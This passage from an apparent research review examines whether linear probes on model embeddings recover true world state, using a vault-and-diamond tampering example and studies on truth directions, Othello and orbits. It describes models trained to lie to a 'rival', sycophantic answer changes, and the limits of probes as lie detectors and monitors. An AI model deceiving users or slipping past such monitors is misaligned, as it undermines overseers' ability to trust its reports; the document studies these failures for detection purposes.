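Dividing the score by C_r gives the share of the attainable variance that the factors take.

*Spectral concentration* measures whether the leading components are themselves functions of the factors. It is the average

$$SC=\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^r R^2(\mathrm{PC}_i\mid z),$$

where R²(PCᵢ | z) is the share of component i's variance that a linear function of z explains.

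The third diagnostic is transfer. For a probe with weights W and offset b, fitted under condition P and tested under condition Q, the score is

$$R^2_{P\to Q}=1-\frac{E_Q\lVert Wh+b-z\rVert^2}{E_Q\lVert z-E_Q[z]\rVert^2}.$$

A linear world model with a small residual should score well on all three, but a wide random embedding can fail all three even when it passes the ordinary forward test.

For the diamond, the only factor is y, and the diagnostics should use only cases where every measurement is positive. Otherwise, a model that can't tell real positives from fake ones can score well. Take model B from the toy example, whose embedding indicates only whether all the measurements are positive. With the vault's mix of 40% real positives, 10% fake positives and 50% other cases, the squared correlation between y and that indicator is 0.2² ÷ (0.24 × 0.25), or about 0.67. Reverse predictivity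 and spectral concentration are both 0.67 too. On the positives alone, the embedding doesn't vary, so there is nothing for y to explain.

### The simulation

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the diagnostics on a problem with a known answer. They drew points from a square, passed each point's two coordinates through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the outputs to small networks. They left some networks with their random weights and trained others to output the coordinates through a linear readout, with or without *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. The table gives the results for embeddings with 1,024 entries.

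| Network | Forward R² (coordinates from embedding) | Reverse R² (embedding from coordinates) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 |
| Random weights | About 1 | About 0.2 |

An ordinary probe can't distinguish the three networks. The forward score for random weights was already close to 1 at a width of about 100. The other two diagnostics separated random from trained networks less well as the networks grew. At 1,024 entries, the random network's spectral concentration reached 0.71, and a probe fitted near the centre of the square transferred fairly well to the edges.

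Weight decay probably matters because it penalizes large readout weights. If the embedding varies by only a small amount a along a coordinate's direction, the readout needs a weight of about 1/a to recover the coordinate, and the penalty on that weight grows as 1/a². The network can reduce this penalty by making the embedding vary more along that direction.

However, the trained networks learned from the true coordinates, whereas a pure prediction model never sees y. In the vault, weight decay penalises the weights of the heads that predict measurements. By the same reasoning, we should expect weight decay to enlarge the measurement direction, and to enlarge the truth direction only as far as the heads use it.

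### The vision models

They then tested pretrained image models, which also learn without labels for the factors. They generated 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two visual styles, underwater and Wild West. Each scene had four people and two animals at known positions (12 coordinates in total). The main model was Meta's DINOv3, which learns from unlabelled pictures. These results are for its 768-entry summary vector, except for the transfer row, which uses the average over image patches.

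| Test | DINOv3 | Same network, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed penalty on the probe | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², penalty tuned for each network | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of the ceiling (underwater style) | 35% | 5% |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation within a style, then in the other style | 0.91, then 0.65 | 0.51, then 0.23 |

Tuning the penalty doubled the random network's forward score. The random network's activations vary much less than DINOv3's, so a fixed penalty restricts its probe more. Anyone who compares a trained network with a random one should tune the penalty for each probe, or the control will look weaker than it is.

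DINOv3 falls between the two extremes. The positions account for far more of the variance in its embedding than in its random copy's, but still far from most of it. Five other pretrained transformers gave similar results. Within the DINOv3 family, the largest model had a higher forward score than the smallest (0.914 against 0.855) but a lower reverse score (0.169 against 0.257). The positions were easier to read from the larger model's embedding, but they accounted for a smaller share of its variance. On 20,000 celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, pretrained models reached 28% to 36% of their ceilings, and random ones reached 7% to 11%.

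A trained model doesn't always score higher than its random copy. On dSprites, a set of images of single simple shapes, DINOv3's reverse score was 0.09 and its random copy's was 0.61. A shape's size and position account for much of the variation in these images, so a random network whose output stays close to its input gets a high reverse score without any training. On some datasets, which model scored higher also depended on how the researchers turned the factors into numbers.

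In an appendix control for the cartoon scenes, a linear probe on the raw pixels, shrunk to 32 by 32, recovered the positions with an R² of 0.995, better than from any of the pretrained models. The pixels' reverse score was 0.17, almost the same as DINOv3's, and they reached 42% of their ceiling. Taking both styles together, DINOv3 reached 31% with its summary vector and 47% with its patch average. Pretraining looks much less impressive compared with the raw pixels than with random weights, which scramble the picture. The scenes therefore can't show that DINOv3 extracted positions that were hard to read from its input. The vault is a better test in this respect, as long as simple features of the program text don't already reveal what happens to the diamond.

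### A small or curved encoding can still be useful

Low scores on these diagnostics rule out only a linear world model of the chosen factors. Suppose an embedding has 1,024 uncorrelated entries with equal variance, and one of them is y. A linear probe recovers y perfectly, so its Real vs Fake AUROC is 1, but y accounts for less than 0.1% of the variance. This embedding would be ideal for a developer who wants to catch fake positives, even though it is almost as far from a linear world model as possible.

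Kutluozen and colleagues say that their own measures give too little weight to factors on sparse or low-variance directions. The measures also give low scores to a factor that the network encodes faithfully along a curve. Hue is a natural example, because it runs in a circle from red back to red. In an earlier set of cartoon faces, the linear probe estimated hue poorly near the two ends of the scale, where almost identical colours have very different numbers.

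High scores don't establish a linear world model either, since random networks also get them on dSprites. For the vault, the direct test of linear readability is still to compare the ground-truth probe's Real vs Fake AUROC with that of its controls. The reverse measures add an estimate of how prominent the truth is.

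## Test whether the probe works on new data and whether the model uses what it reads

A ground-truth probe can outperform every control and still read something other than the truth. Researchers usually test it on cases like those it was trained on, so a probe that reads any feature that coincides with the truth in both sets will get the same score. A developer who can label only the easy cases needs to know whether that feature will still coincide with the truth on the hard ones.

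### What the probe may be reading instead

The probe might read the topic if most of the false cases are about one subject. It might read difficulty, because devious programs tend to look more complicated than simple ones. It might also read common belief. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) probed language models on simple, uncontroversial statements about cities, numbers and translations, and they concede that such statements can't separate truth from common belief.

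The expected measurement is the hardest alternative to rule out because it has the same labels as the truth on trusted cases. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) illustrates this problem with a game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer always agree, so probes for the two get the same training labels.

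In a model that had learned to answer every rival falsely, a probe fitted only to ally trials scored an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. The prescribed answer to a rival is always the opposite of the bit, so the same probe scored 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. The low score alone therefore doesn't show that the model no longer represented the bit. The bit was clearly still readable, because a second probe, fitted to the true bit on both kinds of trial, scored 1.000, although that probe had about twice as many examples and may have read a copy of the bit carried over from the prompt.

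The same mistake would be harder to notice in the vault, because a probe that reads the measurements scores about 0.5, which is also what a probe would score if the embedding contained no information about the diamond.

### Four kinds of transfer

You can find out what a probe reads by fitting it under one condition and testing it under another where the truth and its likely stand-ins no longer vary together.

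| Fit the probe on | Test it on | What a failure would suggest it had read |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | Hard cases | A shortcut that works only on easy cases |
| One topic | Another topic | Words or facts peculiar to the first topic |
| Affirmed statements | Negated statements | An association between words |
| Honest contexts | Misleading contexts | The answer that the context calls for |

For the vault, the first test is to train the probe on trusted programs and test it on untrusted ones. The second is to train it on some tampering templates and test it on others. For the third, one could reverse a report, so that it reads 0 when the diamond is safe. The fourth is to train the probe on programs without tampering and test it on programs with tampering.

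How far the score falls helps identify the stand-in. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* fitted probes to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In early layers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, these probes were almost perfect on similar statements but scored close to 0 on negated ones. A score that low means the feature's relation to truth reversed, as it would if the probe were reading the association between a city and its country. From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe worked on both.

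A failed transfer can also mean that the truth isn't linearly readable under the new condition. Refitting the probe on correct labels from that condition distinguishes the two explanations. In the same experiments, a probe trained on statements about the number of cities in a list of two scored 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82 on them, so the truth was linearly readable there and the first probe had missed it.

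But refitting a probe only on easy cases can mislead. Jayabahu gave a Llama model 14 different system prompts, keeping its weights fixed, and refitted a probe to the ally trials under each prompt. The scores on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A probe fitted under one reference prompt and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials, so the low scores came from the refitting.

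### The "quirky" models of 2023

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, combined two of these tests. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each of eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-answer questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In Bob's addition problems, for example, a sum was labeled correct only if its first digit was one too high.

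The main experiment fitted linear probes to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Mallen and colleagues reported the share of a performance gap that each probe recovered:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{A_{\text{probe}}-A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}}-A_{\text{floor}}}.$$

Each A is an AUROC against the correct answers. The ceiling is a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts, and the floor is a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts. On hard questions, the ceiling averaged 0.87 and the floor 0.53. The best method scored 0.79, which recovers about 75% of the gap. It ran the model on each question once with each possible answer attached and gave the two embeddings to a logistic regression. Without the restriction to easy training questions and hard test questions, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

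Probes on middle layers transferred best. Early layers held little signal, and probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output, including Bob's errors. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose score on Alice's questions exceeded chance by at least 95% as much as the best layer's did. If chance is 0.50 and the best layer scores 0.90, this is the first layer to reach 0.88. The rule needs no labels from Bob's contexts, so a developer with only trusted labels could apply it.

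The networks apparently computed the correct answer even when they didn't need it to give Bob's answer. In the addition task, Bob added one to the first digit of the true sum, so a model would naturally work out the true sum first, and the truth may have been readable only for that reason. In another task, the correct answer was whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, while Bob's answer depended only on whether the second sentence contained a word like "not" or "never". The best method still recovered 86% of the gap on this task, compared with 81% on addition.

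This is encouraging for a developer who must train on easy cases and rely on the results in hard ones. However, the quirky models learned the truth directly from Alice's labels, which a pure prediction model never receives. They are therefore evidence that a truth representation can carry over to misleading contexts, but they provide little evidence about whether predicting measurements creates one.

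### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Quirky models may also be easier to probe than ordinary ones, because each learned from a single narrow set of questions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. It compared their activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning, and the average difference revealed what the training had been about. When the researchers added this difference to the activations of a model trained to prefer cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cat coffee. An AI investigator with access to such clues identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as one that could only question the models.

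A shift that is the same for every prompt moves every score by the same amount, so it can't raise an AUROC by itself. But fine-tuning can also increase the difference a probe looks for. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained five models on wrong answers and probed for the difference between honest and dishonest conditions. The best AUROCs ranged from 0.725 to 0.838 before fine-tuning and rose by 0.162 to 0.275 afterwards. The paper cautions that its probes may partly detect signs of the fine-tuning rather than honesty.

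The same doubt applies to the vault's predictor, which was fine-tuned only on vault programs. In the 2025 study, mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces but sometimes weakened the behaviour the researchers wanted to instil. Repeating the vault experiment with such a mixture would show whether the high probe score depends on narrow training.

### Truth probes in ordinary language models

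Ordinary language models avoid this problem, and researchers have studied truth directions in them since before the quirky models. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that probes on Llama-2 transferred better in larger models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, probes trained on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy.

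They also checked whether the probes only detected how likely a text was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. For negated translations, the correlation between likelihood and truth was −0.89. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance where the correlation was negative, so likelihood alone doesn't explain why the truth probes transfer.

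*How well do truth probes generalise?*, an online post from the same early period, trained about 1,500 probes on 18 datasets. Of the probes from the middle layers onward, 36% reached at least 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the test dataset. But this measure can make weak probes look good. If the best probe for a two-answer dataset is right 60% of the time, random guessing, which is right half the time, reaches 83% of its accuracy.

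More recent work finds that probes transfer widely, with some serious gaps. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but they almost completely failed (AUROCs around 0.55) when the model changed its answer to agree with a user and when the prompt asked it to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the conditions together did well everywhere. So a general truth direction existed, but finding it took labels from the conditions where the narrower probes failed, and a developer has no such labels for untrusted cases.

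Ying and colleagues could predict these successes and failures almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) from a similarity score between the probe for the training condition, w_A, and the probe for the test condition, w_B:

$$\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}.$$

Σ is the covariance of the test embeddings, so this expression is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. That makes it less surprising that the expression predicts performance. Developers also can't use it to foresee a failure, because computing it requires a probe that already works on the new condition.

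Probes can also do worse when the phrasing changes. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to statements, negated them, rearranged their word order and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained and tested fresh probes on each altered version, so their results concern the representation and not just one probe's ability to transfer. True and false statements became harder to separate as the text grew less like the models' pretraining data, even on questions the model answered correctly. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that adding the question "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements also changed the truth direction, by almost 90 degrees in some layers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that probes trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly in chat.

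Difficulty is probably the most relevant obstacle for the vault. Probes trained on one-step sums did worse on two-step sums and worse still on three-step sums. Probes trained on two-step sums still scored below 0.65 on three-step sums. Tracking a diamond through up to nine actions is more like multi-step arithmetic than like recalling which country Paris is in, so a probe's success on simple facts should give a developer little confidence that it will work on the vault.

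Truth directions seem to correspond across models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used only neutral text to fit linear maps between the embeddings of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. When they transferred a probe for truthfulness or sentiment from one model to another, it kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probe. This suggests the probes detect something that different training runs have in common, but widely shared correlates of truth, such as whether a claim is commonly believed, would also transfer.

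### Change the direction and watch the predictions

Transfer tests don't show whether the model uses what the probe reads. To test that, researchers shift the embedding along the probe's direction, or remove that direction, and let the rest of the network run. The claim that the model uses y also implies which predictions should change. In the vault, reading i is positive if the diamond is safe or if tampering makes that reading positive (mᵢ = y OR tᵢ).

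| Case | Intervention | Predicted readings before | Predicted readings after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, no tampering | Shift towards "gone" | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Diamond gone, first report faked | Shift towards "safe" | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Diamond safe, all reports faked anyway | Shift towards "gone" | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

The last row separates the truth direction from the measurement direction. Shifting the measurement direction should turn these readings negative, but removing a diamond that the reports no longer depend on should not change them.

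Marks and Tegmark ran an early version of this kind of test in 2023. They showed Llama-2 statements about Spanish words, asked whether each was true, and shifted the activations along directions taken from other data. A score of 0 means that the shift had no effect. A score of 1 means that the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it labels real truths, or the reverse. These are results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

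| Source of the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| City statements and their negations | Difference between class averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference between class averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The truth directions clearly affected the answers, but so did the direction for likely text, which predicted truth poorly elsewhere. Truth and likelihood are closely correlated in the Spanish statements (0.95), so this experiment can't fully separate their effects. Repeating it on negated statements, where the correlation is negative, would be a stricter test.

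### Why the readable direction and the used direction can differ

The two methods in the table classify the Spanish statements about equally well, yet one steers much better. A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let the embedding be

$$h=(y+n,\;n),$$

where n is something unrelated to the diamond, such as the length of the program. A probe with weights (1, −1) cancels n and recovers y exactly. Suppose that the output heads use only the first number. The readable direction is then (1, −1), while the used direction is (1, 0).

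A shift of length 1 along the probe's direction adds about (0.71, −0.71) to the embedding. This raises the probe's score by 1.41, but raises the number that the heads use by only 0.71. A shift of length 1 along (1, 0), the difference between the average safe case and the average empty one, raises the heads' number by 1, exactly as putting the diamond back would.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between these extremes,

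$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0),$$

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average embeddings of true and false cases and Σ_W is the covariance within each class. In the example, w_λ is proportional to (v + λ, −v), with v the variance of n, so it turns from (1, −1) towards (1, 0) as λ grows. To compare directions fairly, they adjusted each shift until it disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction lay at or beyond the best probing direction, on the side of the difference between averages. A weak effect from shifting a probe's own weights is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores the truth.

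Erasing a direction has a similar problem. *Refit the Probe* gives the example of an embedding h = (y, y), which contains two copies of the truth y. If the probe reads the first copy and the heads use the second, deleting the first leaves the predictions unchanged even though the model relies on y. If the heads also use the first copy, deleting it makes the predictions collapse even though y is still in the embedding. In experiments on small sequence models, the paper deleted each probe's direction and fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked.

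A sounder method is to repeatedly fit a linear probe and delete the direction it uses until no new probe beats chance, then compare the model's loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. In one such test, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, compared with less than 3% for random directions. A nonlinear encoding of y could still survive these deletions.

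Later layers may also undo a change. In *Stories in Space* (2026), a shift at one layer faded within a few layers and didn't alter the model's behaviour. Shifting a range of layers did affect the output.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe by using a sparse autoencoder to split a Gemma model's embedding into features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly they influenced the model's "True" or "False" answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features only on the probe's list and 1% for random features. Some of that difference is expected, because the shared features were chosen partly for their influence on the answer. The small overlap is more informative because it shows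 that a probe's largest weights are a poor guide to what the model uses.

### Syntax probes and performance in 32 models

If probes found what models use, we might expect models with better probe scores to perform better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this for grammar in 32 language models with up to eight billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover the links between words in a sentence, such as from a verb to its subject. They also measured how often each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a slightly altered, ungrammatical one.

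No probe explained more than about 5% of the variation in performance across models, and none of the relationships was statistically significant. When performance was broken down into 13 types of grammatical rule, only one type, the agreement of words like "himself" with the nouns they refer to, showed a significant relationship with any probe. That relationship may be spurious, because the scores of a control probe trained on word meanings instead of syntax correlated strongly with performance on a different type, irregular word forms. On individual sentences, a syntax probe's success at finding the crucial grammatical link matched the model's success on the sentence pair only 40% to 60% of the time, about as often as two unrelated coin tosses would match.

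The models may still use syntax in a form that these probes don't capture, and a comparison between models can't show what happens inside any one of them. But the result gives us reason not to take a higher probe score in one of the vault's predictors as a sign that it relies more on the diamond's true state.

### What each outcome licenses

| Transfer | Further test | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
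| Succeeds | Interventions change predictions as the claim implies | The model uses a readable truth direction in the conditions tested |
| Succeeds | Thorough interventions have no effect | The direction can serve as a detector, but the model probably doesn't use it |
| Fails | A probe refitted on true labels succeeds | The truth is readable, but the original probe isn't a safe way to read it |
| Fails | A refitted probe fails too | There is no evidence of a linear truth direction under the new condition |

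A truth direction that the model doesn't use is still valuable, because a developer only needs a correct score to catch a fake positive. Ying and colleagues' general truth direction separated true from false in every condition but slightly worsened the model's answers when they steered with it. They think such directions may suit monitoring better than control.

The training loss doesn't penalize changes to a direction the model doesn't use, so further training can weaken or rotate that direction without making any prediction worse. Truth directions do move in practice. In the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on factual truth scored 0.74 at detecting answers changed to please a user. In the chat version, which had further training, they scored 0.62. A developer who relies on an unused direction should therefore retest the probe after every model update.

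Training can encourage a model to form and keep a truth direction when the truth helps with later predictions. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) shows this in a one-layer transformer trained on text where true statements tend to appear with other true statements. The network first memorised individual facts and much later began to separate true from false along a line, which lowered its loss on the text that followed. Tracking the diamond can similarly help a model predict the readings in ordinary vault programs, but not in fake positives, where the diamond no longer affects them.

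## What tests on orbits, board games and other known systems found

Researchers know the true state of a simulated solar system or a board game at every step, so they can check whether a model trained only to predict observations has recovered that state. The results vary between systems, and for orbits and the board game Othello they also depend on the test.

### Planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each sequence listed the positions of a star and its planets at regular intervals, and the model had to predict the next position. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999. Newton's laws produce the same orbits from the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, so the researchers wanted to know whether the transformer had learned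 to use those quantities.

They designed an *inductive bias probe*, which looks at how a model generalises from a few new examples instead of reading its activations. It works like this:

1. Choose a candidate state, with a rule φ that assigns each input x to a state φ(x).
2. Make up a small dataset whose outputs depend only on the state. If there are finitely many states, each one can get a random label of 0 or 1.
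3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on this dataset and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with many made-up datasets.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs. Two inputs in the same state should get the same prediction every time, and two inputs in different states should not.

Exact agreement is too strict for continuous quantities such as positions. There, the researchers measure how well the prediction for one input can be worked out from the prediction for another:

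$$\hat I(x_i,x_j)=-\min_{h}\,E_D\big[\ell\big(h(\hat m_D(x_i)),\,\hat m_D(x_j)\big)\big].$$

Here m̂_D is the model after fine-tuning on dataset D, ℓ is a loss, and h is any function from an allowed family. They calculate the same quantity for an "oracle" that receives the true state. A model that generalises from the state should match the oracle's value.

The orbit test used 100 datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the Newtonian state. The transformer matched the oracle poorly. It gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

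They also fine-tuned the transformer to output the force of gravity. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the force vectors poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used symbolic regression (a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers) to find the law behind its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². The search found a different wrong formula in each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance r. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the oracle's predictions.

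This comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer. When a star is much heavier than its planet, the planet's mass cancels out of its equation of motion, so light and heavy planets follow the same path. The force still depends on the planet's mass, which the oracle was given but the transformer had to infer from positions that barely reveal it. But this doesn't explain why distance dropped out of the formula, or why the vectors were poor in our own solar system, where each planet's mass stays the same along its orbit.

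### Changes that bring the force back

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token with a random initial embedding, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. In the released model, a linear probe on the token embeddings recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. Such a poor representation of position would make it hard for the model to compute the distance that gravity depends on.

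Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs to keep errors from building up when the model predicted from its own outputs. A linear readout still didn't recover the force precisely until they also limited how many past positions the model could use.

| Past positions visible | Best probe for force, R² | Best probe for the shape of the ellipse, R² |
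|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

In Newton's mechanics, the last two positions are enough to determine the next one if the time step is short. A model given only those two positions has to compute something like the force, but a model given 100 can fit an ellipse to the path and continue along it, as Kepler did. The models given longer histories predicted better but represented force less precisely.

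This simulated world is simpler than the earlier one. The star stays at the origin and always has the same mass, so the force depends only on the planet's current position, and the model never has to infer a mass. Smooth functions like this force can also be read from wide random features, so the 0.999 needs to be compared with the result from random weights.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the binned coordinates and trained a second output to report each planet's angular momentum. The model's forecasts improved, even though the second output wasn't used to generate them. But Christou and colleagues warn that a better readout of a physical quantity doesn't necessarily make long forecasts more reliable. These models also learned from labels giving true physical values, so they are not pure prediction models. Forecasts also improved when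 the researchers built the distances and relative motions between bodies into the network, which required no such labels.

### Othello and the choice of labels

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player traps a line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of their own discs, the trapped discs change to that player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the list of squares played and had to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening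 moves.

"Emergent World Representations" probed a model trained on Othello moves for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% error on an untrained copy. A small nonlinear probe was wrong 1.7% of the time on the trained model and about 25% on the untrained one. The paper concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

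Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, overturned the second half of that conclusion by changing the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, instead of black or white. On the same model, a linear probe's accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported almost identical figures and found that a linear probe worked even on a single-layer model.

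The exclusive-or explains the difference. Let s be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc's colour, with black as 1 and white as −1, is then

$$c=s\,p.$$

No weighted sum of s and p gives their product, just as no weighted sum of a sensor's reading and its error gave the truth about the diamond. Li and colleagues' linear probe would have worked if they had probed only positions with black to move, because "black" and "mine" would then have been the same label.

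Nanda and colleagues also showed that the model uses these directions. They added a "mine" or "yours" vector to the embeddings to flip one disc, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions had an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. From about mid-game, however, the correct moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board could. With few empty squares left, simpler cues may be enough to find the legal moves. Even in these late positions, flipping a disc changed the predictions correctly, so the model was still using the board.

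### Later criticism of the Othello result

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tests how much of the board a classifier can get right without simulating flips. The classifier is given only which player placed each disc and when, and it labels 80% of the squares correctly as black or white. The linear black/white probe scored 74%, so its accuracy isn't evidence that the model computes flips. For "mine" and "yours", the classifier scores 81% and the linear probe 99%. Like Mallen and colleagues, Garg scores each probe by how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling it closes. The floor is the classifier's accuracy, and the ceiling is 100% because the moves fully determine the board. The "mine" and "yours" probe closes 92% of the gap. The nonlinear black/white probe closes only 45%, although Garg trained it on fewer positions than the original study did. The comparison therefore strengthens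 the 2023 evidence but weakens the 2022 evidence.

Nanda and colleagues' own baseline is less useful because it looks too low. They report about 35% accuracy for a linear probe on an untrained network, but always answering "empty" would score higher.

The inductive bias probe, which Vafa and colleagues also ran on Othello, poses a more serious challenge. They scaled the results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

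| Transformer | Same board, same prediction | Different boards, different predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on moves | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| After training on moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Learning to predict moves made the transformer no better at treating identical boards alike and worse at telling different boards apart. The models tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves, which the loss permits. A pretrained model fine-tuned to output the whole board often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

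These results are compatible with a linear probe that is 99.6% accurate. The made-up datasets give each complete board a random label, which depends on all 64 squares together. A network could represent every square along its own direction, and such labels could still be hard for it to learn. Linear readability is closer to what a developer needs, because whether the diamond is there is a single fact. But inductive bias also matters if the developer fine-tunes the predictor on trusted cases, because that bias then determines whether the network learns the truth or the measurements.

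Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models and sided with the original claim. The models learned similar features of the board, and "unsupervised grounding", which links those features to the board without labelled examples, reached up to 99% accuracy.

### Why a transformer may not keep a compact state

Vafa and colleagues found that an LSTM scored higher than a transformer in an even simpler world, where a marker steps left, steps right or stays put on a line of five positions. The LSTM, a recurrent network with a fixed-size memory, scored 0.78 for treating equal positions alike and 0.92 for telling different ones apart. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although its top prediction was always a legal move.

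Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, attribute this to a transformer's ability to look back at the full history instead of summarising it. Alongside next-token prediction, they add a second training task, in which a small network predicts the transformer's next hidden state from the current one and the next token. They prove that if both predictions are perfect, each hidden state contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. The proof chains the two predictions: the hidden state gives the probabilities of the next token, the state and that token give the next hidden state, and so on to the end of the sequence.

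Such a summary could still leave out the diamond in fooled programs, where no later reading depends on it.

### Extra states in models of neural activity

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they infer the hidden state of a brain circuit from recordings of some of its neurons. They can't observe the true state, so they often judge a model by *co-smoothing*, which measures how well it predicts the activity of held-out neurons from the others. Dabholkar and Barak tested this measure in *When predict can also explain* (2024), using hidden Markov models, which jump between a few hidden states and produce signals with probabilities that depend on the current state. They generated artificial recordings from a "teacher" model that cycled through four states, then fitted 400 "student" models to the recordings, each with 4 to 15 states. All the students had high co-smoothing scores.

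A regression could recover the teacher's state from almost any student. Regressions from teacher to student often did badly, because many students had extra states with no counterpart in the teacher. One student had the correct cycle of four states plus a side branch leading into it. The states on the branch produced the same signals as states in the cycle, so they did not make the predictions worse.

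A probe could still find the diamond despite an error of this kind. But the error would mislead an investigator who took every state in the model for a real feature of the vault, and it would make a readout harder to learn from few labels. Dabholkar and Barak based a test, *few-shot co-smoothing*, on this last effect. They freeze the model and fit a new readout for another group of neurons, using only a few trials (six in the main experiment). Among students whose ordinary scores nearly matched the teacher's, those with more extraneous activity did worse on this test.

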